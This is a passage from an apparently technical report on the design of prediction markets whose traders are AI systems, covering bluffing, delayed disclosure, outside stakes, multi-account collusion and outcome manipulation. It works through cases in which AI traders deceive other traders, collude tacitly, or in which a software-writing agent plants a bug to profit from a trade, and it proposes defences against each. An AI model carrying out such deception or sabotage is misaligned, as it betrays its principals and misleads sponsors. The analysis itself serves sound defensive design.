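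Traders' risk attitudes also determine whether copying a model increases its influence on the price. Suppose one trader believes 0.9, another believes 0.5, and the operator of the first splits it into ten identical copies. If they are Kelly bettors and the copies share the original's money, the price stays at 0.70. With exponential utility, each copy is as willing to take risks as the original, so the price rises from 0.75 to 0.88. Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012) prove in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* that splitting makes no difference for a family of traders whose bets are proportional to their wealth. A sponsor who expects many copies of the same model should probably tie trading limits to the operator's total deposit.

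Storkey and colleagues also tested their markets on standard classification problems. Each trader was a machine-learning classifier whose wealth depended on how well it had predicted the training examples. Markets that mixed traders with different risk attitudes beat single classifiers and random forests, a strong method that combines many decision trees. This is good evidence that a clearing price can combine predictions well. But the researchers programmed every trader to bet its actual belief, so the experiment couldn't test whether systems that choose their own trades would do the same.

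### Traders as noisy steps

Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Interpreting prediction markets*, point out that Beygelzimer and colleagues assume the clearing price without analysing how a market would reach it. In their own model, an automated market maker faces a stream of Kelly bettors drawn at random from a fixed population. Each arrives with wealth W and belief x, buys its Kelly amount at the posted price p, and only then does the price change. In an LMSR, the log-odds of the price rise by

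W(x − p) / (b p(1 − p)).

With b = 10, a trader with one dollar and a belief of 0.8 moves the price from 0.50 to 0.53.

When traders arrive at random, each price update is provably a step of stochastic mirror descent, a relative of the method that trains most neural networks. Such methods reduce an error in small steps, estimating the direction of each step from one random example. Here each trader is an example, the error is the distance between the price and the traders' average belief, and the step size is proportional to 1/b, where b is the market maker's liquidity parameter. If b stays fixed, the steps never shrink, so the price keeps fluctuating around the average.

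As a result, the average of past prices can reflect traders' beliefs better than the latest price does. In one simulation, a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, and each trader sees six flips before trading in an LMSR with b = 10. Over 2,000 trades, the price swung widely, but its running average stayed close to the traders' average belief of 0.586.

Frongillo and colleagues repeated the exercise in runs of 100 trades, using beliefs from a survey about which candidate would win each US state. In a state where respondents disagreed widely, the average price was much more reliable than the latest price at b = 1, but at b = 10 the latest price was better early in trading. Averaging helped much less in a state where most respondents agreed. The simulations compared prices with the respondents' average belief, not the election result, so they measured how well prices summarise opinions.

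They also prove that, under technical conditions, the price around which the market fluctuates approaches the clearing price as b grows. This partly links an automated market maker to the wealth-weighted average. However, their Kelly result relies on the market maker filling whole orders at the posted price, which would let a real trader make the riskless 25-cent trades described above. The modeled traders also never learn from the price.

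A sponsor can report an average of recent prices without changing anyone's incentives, because traders' pay depends only on their trades and the outcome. Averaging makes sense when the price swings back and forth and no news has arrived, but it is a mistake when later traders have learned from earlier ones. If model C studied the trades of A and B before moving the price to 0.8, that price contains more information than the average of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8.

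## Checking whether traders who look ahead will be honest

If model C studies the trades of A and B before it moves the price, A and B can influence what C does. The one-trade proof doesn't cover a trader that profits from this influence by trading again later. Such a trader might withhold its signal (its private information) by leaving the price alone until the others have traded, or bluff by moving the price away from its belief. The profitability of either strategy depends on how the traders' signals are related, which a sponsor can often judge before the market opens.

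### Two questions with opposite answers

Take an LMSR with b = 100 and two risk-neutral traders who trade in the order A, B, A.

The launch question is whether a product will ship on time. It will ship only if the hardware and the software are both ready. Each is ready with probability one half, independently of the other. A knows about the hardware and B knows about the software. The market opens at 0.25.

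If the hardware is ready, A believes the chance of a launch is 0.5. It moves the price there, for an expected profit of 100[0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.75)] = 14.4 dollars. If the hardware is late, A moves the price to 0 (or as close as the LMSR allows) and earns 100 ln(1/0.75) = 28.8 dollars. A's average profit is 21.6 dollars. B then moves the price to 0 or 1, and A has nothing left to correct.

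Now suppose A does nothing on its first turn. If the software is late, B moves the price to 0, which is correct, so A has nothing left to earn. If the software is ready, B moves the price to 0.5. A then knows the answer, so it earns 100 ln 2 = 69.3 dollars whether or not the hardware is ready. Since the software is ready half the time, waiting earns A an average of 34.7 dollars.

The batch question asks whether a batch of parts is faulty, and the chance that it is faulty is 50 percent. A and B have each run a test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If A trades honestly at once, it moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 and expects 19.3 dollars. If A waits, B moves the price to 0.8 or 0.2 first. When the two tests agree, which happens 68 percent of the time, A expects only 8.1 dollars for moving the price further, to 0.94 or 0.06. When they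 disagree, A moves the price back to 0.5 and expects 22.3 dollars. On average, waiting earns A 12.6 dollars.

| Expected profit (dollars) | Launch question | Batch question |
|---|---|---|
| A, if it trades honestly at once | 21.6 | 19.3 |
| B, if A trades honestly at once | 34.7 | 12.6 |
| A, if it waits | 34.7 | 12.6 |
| B, if A waits | 21.6 | 19.3 |
| Total in either case | 56.2 | 31.9 |

The total doesn't depend on what A does, because both signals end up in the final price. A therefore does best by leaving B as little profit as possible, which it does by trading at once on the batch question and waiting on the launch question.

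The sponsor pays the same on average either way. But if A waits on the launch question, the sponsor gets A's information only at the last turn, or never if A's system goes offline first.

### When bluffing pays

Suppose A knows that the hardware is late, B assumes that every price is honest, and the market only allows prices from 0.01 to 0.99. A can pretend that the hardware is ready by raising the price from 0.25 to 0.5, and loses 40.5 dollars on that trade. Half the time the software is ready, and B then raises the price to 0.99. A lowers it to 0.01 and makes 459.5 dollars. On average, A earns 189.2 dollars by bluffing, compared with 27.8 by trading honestly.

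A sensible B would learn to distrust A, so theorists look for an equilibrium, in which no trader can gain by changing its own strategy and everyone interprets the others' trades correctly. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) found one for this kind of question in a restricted game, where A's first trade must either be honest or pretend that the hardware is ready. With even odds, an A whose hardware is late bluffs one time in three. B allows for this and, when the software is ready, raises the price only to 0.75.

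A earns 28.8 dollars on average in this equilibrium, which is more than it would earn by being honest but less than by staying silent, which the restricted game doesn't allow. The price is also misleading after A moves it to 0.5, because someone who knows how often A bluffs would put the chance of a launch at 0.375.

On the batch question, A loses money by bluffing even if B trusts A's trades. If A's test result is "faulty" and A moves the price to 0.2, A expects to lose 63.9 dollars on that trade and recover only 56.0 dollars by correcting the price later.

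### Why the signals matter

The batch question has conditionally independent signals. This means that, for anyone who knows the outcome, one trader's signal says nothing about the other's. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues show that B's expected profit is then

b[H(B's signal, given A's trade) − H(B's signal, given the outcome)],

where H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A can't change the second term, which is 0.500 here. If A stays silent, the first term is 0.693 and B expects 19.3 dollars. If A trades honestly, its trade helps to predict B's test result. The first term falls to 0.627, and B expects 12.6 dollars. No strategy can reveal more about B's signal than A's own signal does, so honesty leaves B the least.

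The result extends to any finite number of traders and turns. If the traders' signals are conditionally independent, everyone reporting honestly at the first opportunity is an equilibrium. It is also the only equilibrium if every signal is informative and no two signals lead to the same belief.

The launch question has unconditionally independent signals, because the state of the hardware says nothing about the software. Let p(a) be the right forecast given A's signal a, let p(a, s) be the right forecast given B's signal s as well, and let D be the distance between two forecasts that determines expected profit. Suppose A holds a but trades as if it held a′, and B believes it. Compared with an honest trade, the bluff costs b D(p(a), p(a′)). Correcting the price afterwards earns an average of b Σₛ Pr(s) D(p(a, s), p(a′, s)). And

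Σₛ Pr(s) D(p(a, s), p(a′, s)) ≥ D(p(a), p(a′)),

because D is convex and, when the signals are independent, averaging p(a, s) over B's signals gives p(a). The correction therefore earns at least as much as the bluff costs, and strictly more if every signal matters whatever the others show. Under that condition, immediate honesty is never an equilibrium once any trader has more than one turn. (The launch question doesn't meet the condition, since the software is irrelevant once the hardware is late, but the direct calculation gives the same answer.) If trading can continue indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals everything after a finite number of trades.

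*What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, by Gao, Zhang and Chen, shows that when traders have independent signals and the number of turns is finite, a trader in any equilibrium reveals its information only after every trader whose last turn comes earlier has finished. The paper also describes a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami, in which human traders' behaviour matched the earlier theory when everyone knew the trading order in advance.

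### Substitutes and complements

Many signals are neither conditionally nor unconditionally independent. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives a more general test, based on whether one signal makes another less or more valuable. For someone forecasting rain, a barometer reading and a glimpse of the sky are substitutes, because each is worth less once the forecaster has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither is much use alone, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

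In the table above, B's signal on the batch question is worth 19.3 dollars alone and 12.6 after A's, so the signals are substitutes. On the launch question, it is worth 21.6 dollars alone and 34.7 after A's, so they are complements. Chen and Waggoner's main theorems use a strong version of this definition. The comparison must also hold when A has revealed only part of its signal or a randomised version of it, because a strategic trader could do either.

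When traders' signals are strictly strong substitutes, every equilibrium is a rush, in which each trader reports honestly before the next newcomer's first turn. When the signals are strictly strong complements, traders delay as long as they can. Both theorems assume that traders can work out each other's signals from honest trades. Conversely, if the signals aren't strong substitutes, some trading order has no equilibrium in which everyone rushes. If they aren't strong complements, some order has no equilibrium in which everyone delays as long as possible.

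The value of a signal depends on the scoring rule, but Chen and Waggoner report that a sponsor can't, in general, turn complements into substitutes by changing the rule. If the sponsor switches the launch question to the quadratic rule, for example, A expects to earn 12.5 dollars by being honest and 25.0 dollars by waiting, so A still waits.

### Which kind of signals do AI systems have?

*The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) distinguishes noisy readings of an outcome from partial views of its causes. Noisy readings are often conditionally independent, as on the batch question, but partial views almost never are. With yes/no signals, partial views can be conditionally independent only if each observer sees every relevant feature except one, and each misses a different one. Wellman and colleagues call this very unrealistic.

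AI forecasters mostly seem to have partial views. For example, one reads sales records, another reads news, and the event depends on both. A sponsor who gives each system exclusive data may make their signals independent, which gives every system a reason to wait. Shared training data has the opposite effect. If two systems have learned the same thing, the first to trade on it takes all the profit, so both hurry. Overlap therefore encourages prompt honesty, but it also means that the systems together have less information to give the sponsor.

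Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues measure the balance between two traders with a complementarity coefficient:

C = (A's profit if it trades first + B's profit if it trades first) / total profit.

A value of C above 1 indicates substitutes, and a value below 1 indicates complements. C is 1.21 for the batch question and 0.77 for the launch question. A sponsor could estimate C from settled questions whose answers the systems don't know. It would ask each system to forecast alone, ask again after showing it the other's forecast, and compare the average gains in log score. An estimate above 1 is encouraging but doesn't prove honesty, because it doesn't account for partial revelation. The systems also have to answer the test questions honestly, so the sponsor should pay for each answer according to an ordinary scoring rule.

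### Whether the price gets there in the end

Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that even when traders delay, the final price will reflect everything they know if the security is separable. A security is separable if there is no starting forecast under which every trader, whatever its signal, would agree on the same price even though their pooled information would give a different one.

*Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) extends the theorem to several securities. If trading continues indefinitely, all information reaches the price in every equilibrium exactly when the securities are separable. In the proof, prices must eventually settle, because each is an average of what later prices might be. If they settled at the wrong value, separability guarantees that at least one trader would disagree with the price. That trader could profit at turn after turn, so it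 can't have been playing its best strategy. The proof doesn't limit how long the information takes to reach the price, and A still waits even though the launch security is separable.

The standard example of failure is the XOR ("exclusive or") security, which pays if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. A sees one coin and B sees the other. Each still puts the chance of a payout at one half, so the price stays at 0.5, although the two traders together know the answer. If A announced how its coin landed, B could earn 69.3 dollars and A would get nothing. Changing the scoring rule can't help, because seeing one coin never changes a trader's forecast.

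An exact tie is unusual, but near-ties are almost as bad. If each coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the market opens at 0.48. The first honest trader then expects to earn only 1.9 dollars, while the trader who follows it expects to earn 67.3, so both would much rather go second.

Separability is hard to check because it depends on what each trader knows. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, show that very few securities are separable no matter what each trader knows. A yes/no security is one of them only if either "yes" or "no" can happen in just one way. The launch security qualifies because the product ships only if both parts are ready.

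They also find that most securities pool all information if traders can buy further evidence cheaply enough. But this requires the security to pay a different amount in every possible situation, which a yes/no security can't do when there are more than two situations. If "yes" and "no" can each happen in at least two ways, pooling may fail however little the evidence costs, unless it is free. Cheap AI research therefore doesn't remove the problem for ordinary yes/no questions.

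### Adding securities

Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan propose to fix this by letting traders express what they know. In their example, a local observer knows whether a candidate will win the Iowa caucus, and an analyst in Washington knows whether the candidate's result in the presidential election will match the Iowa result. If the only security is on the presidency, they are stuck in the same way as the coin-watchers. If the sponsor adds a security on Iowa, the observer can trade it, and the analyst can read its price and then trade on the presidency.

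A market with a security for every combination of answers always separates, which is another reason to run one LMSR over linked questions, as recommended earlier. Such a market can also remove the incentive to wait. If the sponsor of the launch question opens a market on all four combinations of hardware and software, A's information and B's information are each worth 69.3 dollars, whichever of them trades first. A bluff about the hardware no longer misleads B about anything B trades on, so A only recovers the cost of the bluff by correcting it. A is then indifferent between trading now and later, and even a slight penalty on late trades makes prompt honesty strictly better.

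However, the sponsor now pays 138.6 dollars instead of an average of 56.2, partly for details it may not care about. It must also be able to settle the hardware and software questions separately.

Full coverage quickly becomes impractical. If the sponsor doesn't know what the traders know, it may need nearly as many securities as there are combinations of facts in which the event happens, or in which it doesn't, whichever is fewer. With ten yes/no facts and an event that happens in half of their 1,024 combinations, that is at least 511 securities. If the sponsor knows exactly which signals the traders could hold, one security is enough. For two coins, that security could pay 1 dollar if the first lands heads plus 2 dollars if the second does. The final price is then 0, 1, 2 or 3 dollars, which identifies how both coins landed. Finding the smallest adequate set from a given list of ordinary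 securities is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

### One trade each, in a fixed order

The simplest way to stop traders from exploiting a second turn is to let each of them trade only once. On the launch question, A and B would then both trade honestly, and the price would reflect both signals after two trades.

The sponsor also has to fix the order of trades, because a system with only one trade can still choose when to make it. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues show that a trader would choose to go first when the traders' signals are conditionally independent, and second when they are independent. On the launch question, both systems would wait for the deadline. If they then traded at the same moment, neither would have learned from the other.

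Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, prove that a standard market scoring rule needs three conditions for honesty in their model. The order must be fixed in advance, each trader must report once and have no other influence on the rest, and each trader must expect that taking account of the others' information won't lower its profit. In one of their examples, the second trader adds 0.1 to the probability of whichever outcome the price favours, without reasoning about signals. At b = 100, the first trader, which believes the probability is 0.4, expects to lose 0.4 dollars by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.51. This raises the second trader's forecast from 0.7 to 0.8. The first trader then moves the price to 0.4 and expects a total profit of 37.8 dollars. A language model that relies too heavily on the displayed price would be open to the same manipulation, even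 on a question where bluffing a careful trader would lose money.

A system limited to one trade can't react to news that arrives after its turn or correct a later system's mistake, so the last trader has great influence. The trading order also affects pay. The second trader earns 13.1 dollars more than the first on the launch question and 6.6 less on the batch question. Drawing the order by lot and announcing it before trading starts is fair and keeps the order out of the traders' control. The one-trade limit also relies on each operator entering only one system, and on the systems not communicating outside the market.

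Ghoneim and Williamson also design markets that keep traders honest without the three conditions. Their version for traders who choose their own timing pays each trader as if it had traded immediately after whichever report would be most profitable for it to replace, so no trader gains by waiting. The payments no longer cancel, so the sponsor must be able to cover a large loss to every trader. With ten systems, b = 100 and prices kept between 0.01 and 0.99, the sponsor's worst-case loss rises from 68.3 dollars (opening at 0.5) to 4,595 dollars, which few sponsors would pay for better timing.

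### Paying less for late trades

Dimitrov and Sami proposed discounting later trades. The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* covered their work in 2008 and warned that profitable bluffing could be widespread. In the version that Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues analyse, the market multiplies profits and losses by a number δ between 0 and 1 in the second round, by δ² in the third, and so on. This is equivalent to lowering b each round while holding the price fixed. The scoring rule is still strictly proper within each round. The sponsor's maximum loss doesn't rise, because the total payment is a weighted average of what the sponsor would have owed if trading had stopped at each round's closing price.

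The discount has to be steep on the launch question. If the hardware is ready, A expects 14.4 dollars from an honest trade and 34.7 from waiting, so δ must be below about 0.41 for A to prefer the honest trade. If the hardware is late, δ must be below about 0.30 to stop A from bluffing a trusting B, even with prices limited to between 0.01 and 0.99. Without such limits, no discount is enough, because A can make B's mistake as large as it likes. On the question with the two 60 percent coins, δ would have to be about one fortieth.

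With a milder discount, traders may still bluff, but the price improves anyway. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues prove this for two traders with independent signals who alternate indefinitely. Measure the price's remaining error by the profit that traders could still make, undiscounted, by moving it to the right forecast. In every equilibrium, the expected error after k rounds is at most

(total profit − A's profit if it trades first − B's profit if it trades first) / (1 − δᵏ).

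Each trader can expect to earn at least what it would by trading first. Most of that money must therefore be paid out in the early rounds, which is possible only if the price improves. For the launch question with δ = 0.5, the error starts at 56.2 and is at most 26.2 after one round and 17.4 after two. The same argument applies to the rest of the game, so the error shrinks exponentially. The proof excludes cases like XOR, where trading first earns nothing.

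The main drawback of discounting is that it also reduces the reward for real news that arrives late. With δ = 0.3, the database search worth 8.2 dollars in the first round is worth only 2.5 in the second. Discounting therefore suits questions on which the systems already hold most of their information when trading starts. If important news will arrive on a known date, the sponsor can open a new market at full stakes afterward, though a trader who expects this may save its signal for the new market.

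### Closing at a random time

A random closing time gives a risk-neutral trader a similar reason not to wait. If the market has only a 40 percent chance of staying open for A's second turn, A's expected profit from waiting on the launch question falls from 34.7 to 13.9 dollars, just below the 14.4 it expects from trading honestly when the hardware is ready.

Discounting seems better than random closing in most cases. Under random closing, a trader with late news earns full pay if the market is still open, but 60 percent of the time it has already closed and the news never reaches the price. If the market closes between a bluff and its correction, the false price becomes the sponsor's forecast. Random closing also requires that no trader can predict or influence the closing time. A sponsor would need to draw the time from a source that the AI systems can't read, and avoid revealing it through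 maintenance schedules or settlement dates.

### Training each trade as a separate episode

With AI systems, the developer can also try to change what the trader cares about. When profit is the training reward, the developer decides how much trading counts as one episode, the period over which rewards are added up. If an episode covers a whole market, training rewards a bluff that brings a profit three trades later. To aim for a myopic trader, to which the one-trade proof applies, the developer can make each trade its own episode, with the change in score as the only reward, so that training gives no credit for setting up a later profit.

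Myopic traders also pool their information quickly. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan prove that they finish pooling it in a finite number of rounds if and only if the securities are separable. So this training would fix the delay on the launch question, but a myopic trader still wouldn't move the price of the XOR security.

Unlike a limit of one trade each, myopic training lets systems respond to news and to each other as often as the sponsor wants. But on the launch question, a myopic A earns 13.1 dollars less than one that waits, so an outside operator who keeps the profits has a strong incentive to train on total profit instead. Myopic training is therefore realistic mainly when the sponsor trains the systems itself or can verify how someone else trained them.

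Even then, traders could still learn to look ahead in several ways. A developer who trains twenty versions on single trades and keeps the one with the highest profit over whole markets is selecting for bluffing. The reward for a single trade could also encourage bluffing if it included gains on securities bought earlier. A system might also have learned to plan ahead from other training, and could apply that skill if its instructions mention total profit or its memory includes its own past trades. Developers can remove those cues, but only tests on the trained system can show whether it ignores later turns.

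### Choosing a remedy

If the systems mostly have noisy readings of the same fact, as on the batch question, an ordinary open market is fine, and restrictions would only slow down corrections. If they hold different pieces of information that must be combined, the sponsor should first check whether it has the budget to ask about each piece separately, because doing so deals with both stuck prices and delay. For systems the sponsor trains itself, single-trade episodes take few enough resources to use in either case.

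The safest starting point for outside systems and a question that the sponsor can't split up is to let each system trade once, in an order drawn by lot. The sponsor can then add a second round at much lower stakes to let in late news. On the launch question, a second round with b = 20 would be safe by the calculations above. If A's hardware is ready, A expects 14.4 dollars from honesty and 6.9 from waiting. If its hardware is late, it expects 27.8 from honesty and 5.4 from bluffing. But the sponsor has to know how the signals combine to choose those stakes. A sponsor who doesn't know should keep the second round very small or leave it out.

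## Outside stakes, shared ownership and influence over the outcome

Limiting each system to one trade stops it from misleading the others and then profiting in the same market. The limit doesn't help if the system's operator gains elsewhere from a false price, owns a second system in the market, or can influence the outcome. If the sponsor acts on the price, that can also give traders a reason to lie.

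### A stake in the price

In 2005 and 2006, GE Energy ran a market in which employees traded securities on ideas for new technology. The ideas with the highest average price over the last five days received research funding, so anyone who wanted an idea funded had a reason to buy it, whatever they thought of its merits.

A stake like this does the most damage when its holder trades last. Suppose an operator receives K dollars times the final price from outside the market. With belief x, it chooses the price p that maximises

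b[x ln p + (1 − x) ln(1 − p)] + Kp,

and setting the slope to zero gives

p − x = (K/b) p(1 − p).

With b = 100, K = 100 (a dollar for each percentage point) and a belief of 0.6, the operator moves the price to 0.775. Compared with an honest trade, it expects to lose 7.7 dollars in the market and gain 17.5 dollars outside it. Raising b to 1,000 lowers the price to 0.623 but also multiplies the sponsor's maximum loss by ten.

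*Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues) studies the opposite order, in which the trader with an outside stake goes first, a disinterested trader goes second, and both know about the stake. For example, a health agency might buy flu vaccine according to the market's forecast of a widespread outbreak, so a vaccine maker would want the final price to be high.

In one of their numerical examples, scaled to b = 100, the maker again gains a dollar per percentage point. It believes the chance of an outbreak is 0.64 if its private signal is high and 0.54 if it is low. Whatever the second trader knows, a high signal raises the right forecast by 0.1, so convincing the second trader that the signal is high is worth 10 dollars. A maker with a low signal could move the price to 0.64 at an expected cost of only 2.1 dollars. The second trader knows this and won't treat a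 price of 0.64 as proof that the signal is high.

Trading can still reveal the maker's signal, because a maker with a high signal can afford a more extreme trade than one with a low signal pretending it is high. With a low signal, moving the price above 0.747 costs the maker more than the 10 dollars it could gain. With a high signal, the cost doesn't reach 10 dollars until 0.827. So a maker with a high signal moves the price to 0.747, the second trader believes it, and the final price reflects both signals. The maker expects to earn 2.8 dollars less than it would from an honest trade, and the second trader gets that money. The sponsor pays the same as if both had been honest, because the final price is the same.

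This kind of equilibrium exists exactly when a maker with a high signal is willing to move the price at least as far as a maker with a low signal would. That is always true if the maker's signal and the second trader's signal are independent. It can fail if a low signal makes it likely that the second trader holds information that would make pretending to have a high signal very profitable. In a case built like one of the paper's examples, being believed is worth about 4 dollars to a maker with a high signal and 96 dollars to one with a low signal, so a maker with a high signal can't prove it through any trade. Even when the informative equilibrium exists, there may be others in which the maker hides some or all of what it knows.

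Secret stakes are worse than declared ones. If the second trader knows only that the first may have a stake, a price of 0.64 could come from a disinterested trader with a high signal or an interested one with a low signal. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that full revelation is then impossible if the stake is large enough to make it attractive to fake a high signal. A sponsor should therefore require operators to declare what they gain from the price, and have those with stakes trade before those without. The sponsor can also raise b. In the flu example, honest trading is safe once b reaches about 476, because moving the price to 0.64 on a low signal then costs the trader the full 10 dollars.

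An operator that hides its stake may reveal it by always pushing prices in the direction that suits it and losing money. In the example above, if the market opens at 0.5, the operator that trades last loses an average of 5.6 dollars per question, but its result on a single question typically varies by about 60 dollars. The sponsor would therefore need several hundred questions to distinguish the loss from bad luck.

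### Whether other traders undo the damage

If another system could trade after the last trader and knew that the right probability was 0.6, it could move the price from 0.775 back to 0.6 and expect to earn the 7.7 dollars that the last trader gave up.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that manipulation can improve forecasts. In its model, a manipulator wants the price near a target that the other traders don't know. These traders correct for the target's average value, so that average has no effect on prices. More uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it makes informed trading more profitable. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson says that a manipulator's trade makes the price less accurate if everyone else's behaviour is held fixed. But if traders expect manipulators, he argues, they do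 more research and trade more, which makes prices more accurate on average, though this isn't absolutely guaranteed.

A laboratory experiment by Hanson and others supports the argument. Half the subjects earned a bonus for raising the median price, and everyone knew that these manipulators were present but not who they were. The manipulators offered higher prices, the others accepted trades at lower prices to compensate, and prices were no less accurate as a result.

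Evidence from real markets is less reassuring. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed random bets in 817 markets on the forecasting site Manifold, where an automated market maker sets prices by the constant-product rule. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in some markets, lowered it by 5 in others, and left the rest alone, so the gap between the first two groups started at about 10 points.

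| Time after the bets | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Markets recovered faster when traders could also check Metaculus for a forecast on the same question. In those markets, 47 percent of the shock had faded after a week, compared with 23 percent in the others, though this difference was only weakly significant. The shock faded by 31 percent in markets with above-median trading volume and by 19 percent in those with less trading. Manifold's users played mainly for reputation and charitable donations, but a smaller follow-up with a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

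The experiment doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea. Traders on Manifold had little reason to expect random bets, so the experiment measured the effect of unexpected bets, and a 5-point move is small enough to be mistaken for a reaction to news. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that larger shocks might be less persuasive. Still, a sponsor with a dozen AI systems and a modest subsidy has a market closer to a quiet one on Manifold than to Hanson and Oprea's model, so a plausible false price would probably last. Limited direct evidence on language models comes from Galanis (2026). In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis opened markets at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and found no detectable average effect on accuracy, though the opening price did matter in the hardest of four puzzles.

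The Metaculus comparison suggests a practical defence. The sponsor can ask one capable system for a forecast without showing it the price, and either publish that forecast or let the system trade last. A large gap between the system's forecast and the market's is a warning sign of manipulation but not proof, because the market price may reflect information the outside system doesn't have.

### Several accounts with one owner

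An operator that enters several copies of a system gains nothing by splitting a trade among them, because the intermediate prices cancel out and the copies together earn what one account would. Fortnow and Sami prove that under their Scaled Scoring Mechanism for traders with small budgets, traders also gain nothing by splitting a trade across identities.

The same cancellation applies when all the traders in the market collude. Together they receive the score of the final forecast minus the score of the opening one, as a single forecaster would, so they expect the most when the final price equals their joint belief. A complete coalition can help the sponsor. On the launch question, A and B would no longer have a reason to wait for each other. They would pool what they know about the hardware and software, trade at once and share an expected 56.2 dollars. On the XOR security, neither trader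 alone ever moves the price, but together they know the answer and earn 69.3 dollars. This works only if the members tell each other the truth and agree on how to divide the money.

With outsiders in the market, the coalition's profit becomes

score of final forecast − score of opening forecast − outsiders' profit,

so it also gains by leaving the outsiders less, or by making them lose. An owner with one account before an outsider and another after it has the two turns that the one-trade limit was meant to prevent. In Ghoneim and Williamson's example of a trader who leans towards the displayed price, having both turns nearly doubles the other trader's profit compared with having only the later one. They note that an agent can get a similar advantage by influencing the others through messages outside the market. The earlier test of signals still applies if the sponsor treats the allies as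 one trader holding all their information. If that information is conditionally independent of what the outsiders know, the coalition has no reason to delay or bluff.

Extra accounts also defeat any rule that the sponsor applies per account. At b = 100, in a market that opens at 0.5, a trader with a deposit limit of 50 dollars can raise the price only to 0.70, but a second account lets it reach 0.82. Free credit is more dangerous. Suppose the sponsor gives each account 50 dollars to trade with, pays out any profit and forgives any loss. An owner with two accounts can spend one account's money on yes and then the other's on no. It collects 33.2 dollars if the answer is yes and 64.4 if it is no, and the price ends at 0.42 although the owner knew nothing. If the sponsor instead combines the two accounts before paying, the owner loses 16.8 dollars on yes and gains 14.4 on no, which is the ordinary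 payment for moving the price to 0.42.

Sponsors should verify who controls each account and give each owner one turn, one deposit limit and one combined settlement. An account that keeps losing money to the same later account is a warning sign of shared ownership, especially if outsiders trade in between. But a strong system correcting a weak one produces the same pattern, so sponsors also need evidence of who owns the accounts.

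Identity checks can't detect a private agreement between separate firms, or cooperation that systems learn without one. *The Market Is the Reward* cites research in which language-model agents tacitly colluded in pricing games even when instructed not to. Sellers in those games all gain from high prices, whereas traders in a scoring-rule market can gain as a group only by improving the final forecast. The finding is more worrying for a market where some systems could ally against others.

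### Power to bring about the outcome

The mathematics so far has assumed that traders can't affect the event. A trader who can make an outcome happen buys it while it is cheap, pushes its price from p to nearly 1, brings it about and collects

b ln(1/p).

Under the logarithmic market scoring rule with liquidity parameter b, a trader who starts buying an outcome at price p and then causes it can earn up to b ln(1/p). With b = 100 and p = 0.1, that is 230.3 dollars. The same formula gives the sponsor's worst-case loss when p is the opening price of the least likely outcome. A sponsor who doubles b to pay for more research therefore also doubles the most a trader can earn by interfering.

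Preventing something is often easier than achieving it. Suppose an AI agent that writes the software for the product launch also trades on whether the launch will be on time, and the price is 0.9. If the agent does its job and is certain of success, it can earn 10.5 dollars by moving the price to 1. If it plants a bug and sells instead, it can earn 230.3 dollars. With a deposit limit of 50 dollars, it could still earn 151 dollars from sabotage. Partial influence is worth much less. If the agent could only raise the chance of a delay from 0.1 to 0.3, its expected profit would be 15.4 dollars, before any penalty for getting caught.

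Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied this problem in 2009 for forecasters who can take hidden actions. According to Chen, Gao and colleagues, the 2009 paper characterised all the proper scoring rules that reward honest estimates without encouraging undesirable actions. One way to do both is to add a fixed bonus for the desired outcome, which can make the forecaster prefer that outcome without changing which report is best. In the launch example, a bonus of 219.7 dollars for a punctual launch makes up the difference between 230.3 and 10.5, up to rounding. In a market, the sponsor has to pay this bonus separately to every trader who could sabotage the launch, because a constant added to the scoring rule cancels when each trader pays the previous report's score. Reducing b to 10 cuts the necessary bonus to 22 dollars, but it also cuts the reward for forecasting.

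When several traders share control of the outcome, they can collude without communicating. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people who each hold some private information, trade once in turn, and then vote. The security pays $1 if both vote yes, 50 cents if they split, and nothing if both vote no. The market opens at 0.5.

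If the second person is likely to trade, the first moves an LMSR price to 0.8 (or 0.2), the second moves it to 1 (or 0), and both vote to match. The second person's vote therefore doesn't depend on their own information. At b = 100 and a price of 0.8, the first earns 47.0 dollars and the second 22.3, which together equal the sponsor's maximum loss. The first stops at 0.8 because the second could also earn 22.3 dollars there by voting no and moving the price to 0.5. At a higher price, the second would earn more by splitting the vote in this way.

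If the second person is likely enough to stay out of the market and vote honestly, the first does best by setting the price to the expected result, which makes the price informative again. That likelihood usually has to be very high. Under the quadratic rule, if the first person thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the other favours yes, the two collude unless the second stays out more than 95 percent of the time. Chakraborty and Das extend the result to a broad family of scoring rules in *Trading On A Rigged Game*.

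The final price in the collusive case is perfectly accurate, so a good forecasting record doesn't show that the market is harmless. A better warning sign is a large trade towards an unlikely outcome by someone who had access to the event shortly before it happened, though that trader may only have been well informed. *The Market Is the Reward* recommends not listing contracts that reward causing the event, which is the safest policy where the harm would be serious. For other questions, the sponsor can exclude people who control the outcome and keep b small. Excluding them loses information, since the engineer who could delay a product also knows most about when it will be ready.

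### Forecasts that change the event

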